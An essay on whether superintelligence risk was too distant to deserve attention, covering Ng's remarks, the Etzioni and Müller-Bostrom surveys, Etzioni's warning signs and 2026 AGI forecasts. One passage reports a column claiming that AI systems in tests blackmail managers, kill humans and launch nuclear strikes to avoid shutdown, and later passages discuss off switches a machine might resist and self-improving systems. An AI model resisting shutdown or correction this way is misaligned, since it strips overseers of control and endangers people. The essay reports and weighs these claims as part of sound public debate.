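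### When the warnings come from inside

In 2014 sceptics could point out that, apart from Russell, the people giving the warnings did not build AI. Now people who build it are giving warnings too. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all backed calls for a slower pace this year, and employees have resigned over the danger. Hassabis, who in 2015 thought the reality was "not so extreme" as the media's images, is among those who want to slow down. Hinton and Bengio have changed their positions the most. They once doubted how soon or how far machines would surpass people, and have since signed a call for a ban on superintelligence.

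LeCun has hardly changed his view. In 2023 he called the predictions of doom "preposterously ridiculous", in an article that The Living Library reposted. He, Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and all three had signed the open letter of 2015. Counting eminent people on each side therefore still doesn't settle the question.

The usual reason for distrusting the warnings has changed because different people now give them. Galanos doubted whether Hawking and Musk knew enough about AI. That doubt doesn't apply to the people who run the leading AI companies, so critics now ask what they stand to gain, for instance from licences that would keep out competitors. Ignorance and self-interest are both good reasons to check what someone says, but neither proves him wrong. Checking is also easier now, because a journalist in 2015 had only Bostrom's arguments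 and other people's opinions of them, while a journalist today can read investigators' reports on what the agents at OpenAI did.

Some writers think the danger still gets too little attention. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention*, a preprint written after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, argues that public debate about AI rarely focuses on existential threats. When the press does cover these threats, it still tends to leave out the conditions under which they would arise. In a newspaper column, *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch writes that AI systems "invariably" behave badly in tests that give them a reason to, and that they will blackmail managers, kill humans and even launch nuclear strikes to avoid being switched off. The scenarios in such tests are imaginary, and some models misbehave far less often than others.

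## Was the danger too distant to deserve attention?

Many sceptics in the mid-2010s thought superintelligence was so far off that it made no sense to work on controlling it yet. They did not claim that people could control it. Their argument could be right even if a superintelligence would be as dangerous as Bostrom feared, but it depends on forecasts, some of which can now be checked.

### Overpopulation on Mars

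The best-known version of this argument came from Ng, Baidu's chief scientist. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and pollution might then kill some of them, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or even thousands of years. Bostrom was worried about a machine with the wrong objective, not an evil one, but the argument about distance applies equally to both.

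Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He also made it in writing, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*. There he added that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", and pointed to job losses as a problem AI would actually cause.

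He had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. Translation software had been trained on almost every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it translated much worse than people who had read a fraction as much. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Language models now translate far better than the software of 2015, so he seems to have been wrong that software had to learn as people do before it could translate well. But they were trained on far more text, so he was right that people learn from much less.

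The comparison with Mars assumes that the problem would arrive slowly and visibly. A colony would take generations to become overcrowded, and its people could stop new settlers from coming. In *Human Compatible*, Russell instead compared the situation to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. Settlers need air on the first day, so somebody has to work on it before they leave.

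LeCun took a milder position, according to a commenter on *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 forum thread (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). He thought human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was, and that people should discuss these issues but not act on them yet. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from the same year, argued that the leading people on the other side agreed with two points sceptics kept making, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. It also recalled that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, used to say that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. Someone that uncertain about the date can't be confident that it is distant.

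### Two surveys of experts

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with an anonymous survey. In March 2016 the AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who had made major contributions to the field, usually for at least a decade. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question, about when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 fellows (41 per cent) replied.

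| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, in an article arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he could count 92.5 per cent of the fellows as agreeing with him. In Carmichael's *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, Etzioni allowed that the danger was reasonable to think about over 50 to 100 years, though not urgent. Carmichael adds that many fellows would have answered "several centuries" if they could. Nobody can check this from the replies, because fellows who expected superintelligence in 2045 or in 2700 would all have chosen "more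 than 25 years".

His target was the survey Bostrom had used in his book. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 50% chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also asked how likely each of five long-term effects on humanity was. The worst of these, "extremely bad", meant an existential catastrophe.

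| Group | Replies | Even chance of such a machine by (median) | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad effect | Average chance of an extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
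| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and those people were much more worried than the others. The 18 per cent average that newspapers repeated therefore probably overstates how worried ordinary AI researchers were. The most cited authors gave 8 per cent, which is still a large chance of existential catastrophe.

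Sceptics may also have been less willing to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that the majority who did not reply expected later dates, but three answers are too few to rule it out.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

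Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and then found that Etzioni was counting him among the people who saw no threat. He wrote a reply with Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist and, according to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, a research associate there.

Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger, and more than half of the most cited authors who replied to them put the chance of a bad or extremely bad effect at 15 per cent or more. That is at least 15 people, a small number, but Etzioni had no comparable figure.

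Dafoe and Russell also argued that the dates in the two surveys were consistent. The most cited authors gave an even chance of a human-level machine by 2050, and an even chance that a machine far better than people in most professions would follow within 30 years. A researcher with those views would expect superintelligence in about 2080 or later, and so would have told Etzioni "more than 25 years". Bostrom himself thought the experts' dates were too early. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, since 60 of the 80 fellows expected it some day.

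They objected mainly to the idea that a risk more than 25 years away is no risk. By that reasoning, people could ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also rejected Etzioni's complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. An engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down has not forgotten that it produces electricity.

Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted the apology. He was pleased that they all wanted scientists to judge claims about AI risk by data and thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't defend the step from "more than 25 years" to "no threat", and wrote that time would tell about the remaining disagreements.

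The exchange settled that Etzioni's survey showed only that few leading researchers expected superintelligence soon, which Bostrom had never denied. The survey left open how dangerous a superintelligence would be and how much work the danger deserved in 2016.

### When to start

To decide when to start preparing for a danger, people need to know both when it will arrive and how long the preparation will take. Suppose superintelligence arrives in either 2041 or 2066, and learning to control it takes either 10 or 40 years. The table gives the latest year researchers could start and still finish in time.

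| | The work takes 10 years | The work takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives in 2041 | 2031 | 2001 |
| Superintelligence arrives in 2066 | 2056 | 2026 |

If the work takes 10 years, Ng could safely have ignored the problem in 2016 and for at least 15 years afterwards. If it takes 40 years and superintelligence arrives in 2041, researchers in 2016 were already 15 years late. Both cases are consistent with the fellows' most popular answer, "more than 25 years", so that answer alone was not enough to work out when to begin. The start date also depends on how long the work takes, which nobody knew in 2016 or knows now.

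Ng's remark about productivity is a better argument than his remark about centuries. Early researchers have to guess what the machine will be like, while later ones will have better tools and a real system to study. Research since then partly supports him. The 2015 work on corrigibility assumed that designers could write a machine's scoring rule, which developers of trained networks can't do. But debate between AI systems, proposed in 2018, has become more useful now that models are good enough to take part. Some of the work also has to happen in order, because nobody can test a method before someone has thought of it, and adding researchers later can't cut a five-year trial to six months.

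### Rutherford and Szilard

Dafoe and Russell cited a confident forecast that went wrong. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible.

The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible in his own field, which counts most against the 20 fellows who answered "never". It is weaker evidence that a danger can arrive without warning, because Szilard had only an idea. Physicists did not discover fission until 1938, and the first bomb exploded in 1945. The twelve years between Szilard's idea and the bomb would be enough time for the shorter of the two research programmes in the table.

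Russell also chose the example because the expert was wrong, and someone else could choose examples of people predicting breakthroughs that didn't arrive on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions about AI, and by September had settled five. Only one had come true, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but the failures are still a reason not to rely on Rutherford's example alone.

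### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Etzioni suggested watching for warning signs instead of arguing about dates. He named four and called them canaries, after the birds that gave miners early warning of gas. At least one of the four signs has clearly appeared. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* reprints his article in full with a critic's comments.

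| Warning sign | What Etzioni was looking for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that formulates its own learning problems | A system that decides what it needs to learn and how, as a person does who wants to drive | Partly here. AI agents have devised and revised training methods, but people chose the faults to fix and built the tests |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level, even in unusual situations | Partly here. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but only in areas that their operators have chosen |
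| AI doctors | A system that interviews patients, considers complications and consults colleagues | Not here. Models answer many medical questions well, but people still do the whole job |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation with a machine on a rich topic | Here. Current language models do this every day |

Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know, and he wrote that it was hard to believe an AI was poised to take over the world when it couldn't understand the word "it". Current language models have no trouble with the question. He had made a similar point in 2016 with a school science test. None of 8,000 teams could get a program to score above 60 per cent on it, but such tests are no longer a serious obstacle either.

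Self-driving cars and AI doctors have arrived more slowly. Etzioni also predicted in 2016 that driving would be only a hobby in 25 years, and that prediction has until 2041 to come true. Slow adoption may be a poor measure of ability, though, because hospitals and cities will want more evidence of safety than software companies do. If so, an AI might be able to do most of a doctor's work years before anyone allows it to.

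The sign about learning problems matters most for control, because a system that can direct its own learning might help build its successor. In *2027*, a personal blog post from November, The Random Archivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". But Brin described Google's researchers and models as working together, so people were still part of the process.

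Etzioni said that once one of his warning signs appeared, there would be "ample time" to design robust off switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic replied that little time would be left, because by Etzioni's own account human-level AI would be close by then. The critic compared Etzioni's plan to waiting for a local outbreak before funding the agencies that prepare for pandemics. A commenter added that people need to know early which kinds of AI are easiest to control, because the knowledge is of little use once companies have committed to another kind. Language models have held substantive conversations for several years, and nobody yet knows how to build an off switch that a capable machine could not resist. Human-level AI has not arrived, so this doesn't refute Etzioni, but the work is clearly taking longer than he implied.

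Etzioni also accused Bostrom of repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the punishment for being wrong is infinite. The accusation would be fair if the chance of danger were one in a trillion. Etzioni's critic replied that people wear seat belts to guard against risks much less likely than the arrival of human-level AI. Etzioni's own survey supports the critic, because six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years.

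### The forecasts in 2026

The first of Etzioni's periods ended in March 2026. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the fellows were right that none of them chose the ten-year answer. This does little to support the argument that the danger was too distant to deserve attention, because Bostrom had not expected a superintelligence by then either. The second period, in which six fellows expected superintelligence, has just begun and runs to 2041.

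Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had made a bolder forecast. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reports that he expected AI to pass the human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened", a qualification that makes the forecast hard to disprove.

Forecasters now mostly ask about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which has many definitions but is close in meaning to human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the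 cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and a "first general AI system". According to Longterm Wiki, the latter must pass a very hard Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well in tests of academic knowledge and programming. Hassabis defines general AI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

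| Forecaster | What is to arrive | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, by its definition | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 25% chance by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 | |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
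| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition | 2028 or 2029 | |

Other copies of the Metaculus list from the same month give dates a year or two later, so the exact months deserve little weight. The experts' dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80 per cent likely. Multiplying by that 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

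Different definitions explain part of the gap of about 20 years between these forecasts. A system could meet Hassabis's definition and still fail the institute's test because it was too expensive or only average at one profession. Metaculus requires some skill with physical objects, which the institute leaves out. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites an AAAI survey from March 2025 in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Hassabis also says that AI still needs to learn continuously from experience, remember better and reason more reliably (*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Tom's Guide, 2026), but he expects researchers to solve these problems soon.

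Recent progress has mostly been faster than the cautious forecasters expected. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April, the best result at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

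In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. This is consistent with the failed predictions that AI Forecast Ledger recorded, since a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

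The forecasts are unstable. The Decoder reported that Metaculus's estimate for general AI had moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2026, which now looks too early. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that nearly all the forecasters it followed moved their dates later during 2025, while everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In December 2025 Hassabis still thought AGI could be five to ten years away. The most alarming forecasts are about superintelligence. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts say it may arrive as soon as the following year.

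Even the slower forecasts would undermine the argument that the danger is too distant to deserve attention. If there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, and learning to control it takes ten years, researchers who want to be ready for that possibility must start by 2029. Ng still thought in October 2023 that people vastly exaggerated the threat of extinction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023). He may be right, but few forecasters would now defend that view by saying the danger is hundreds of years away.
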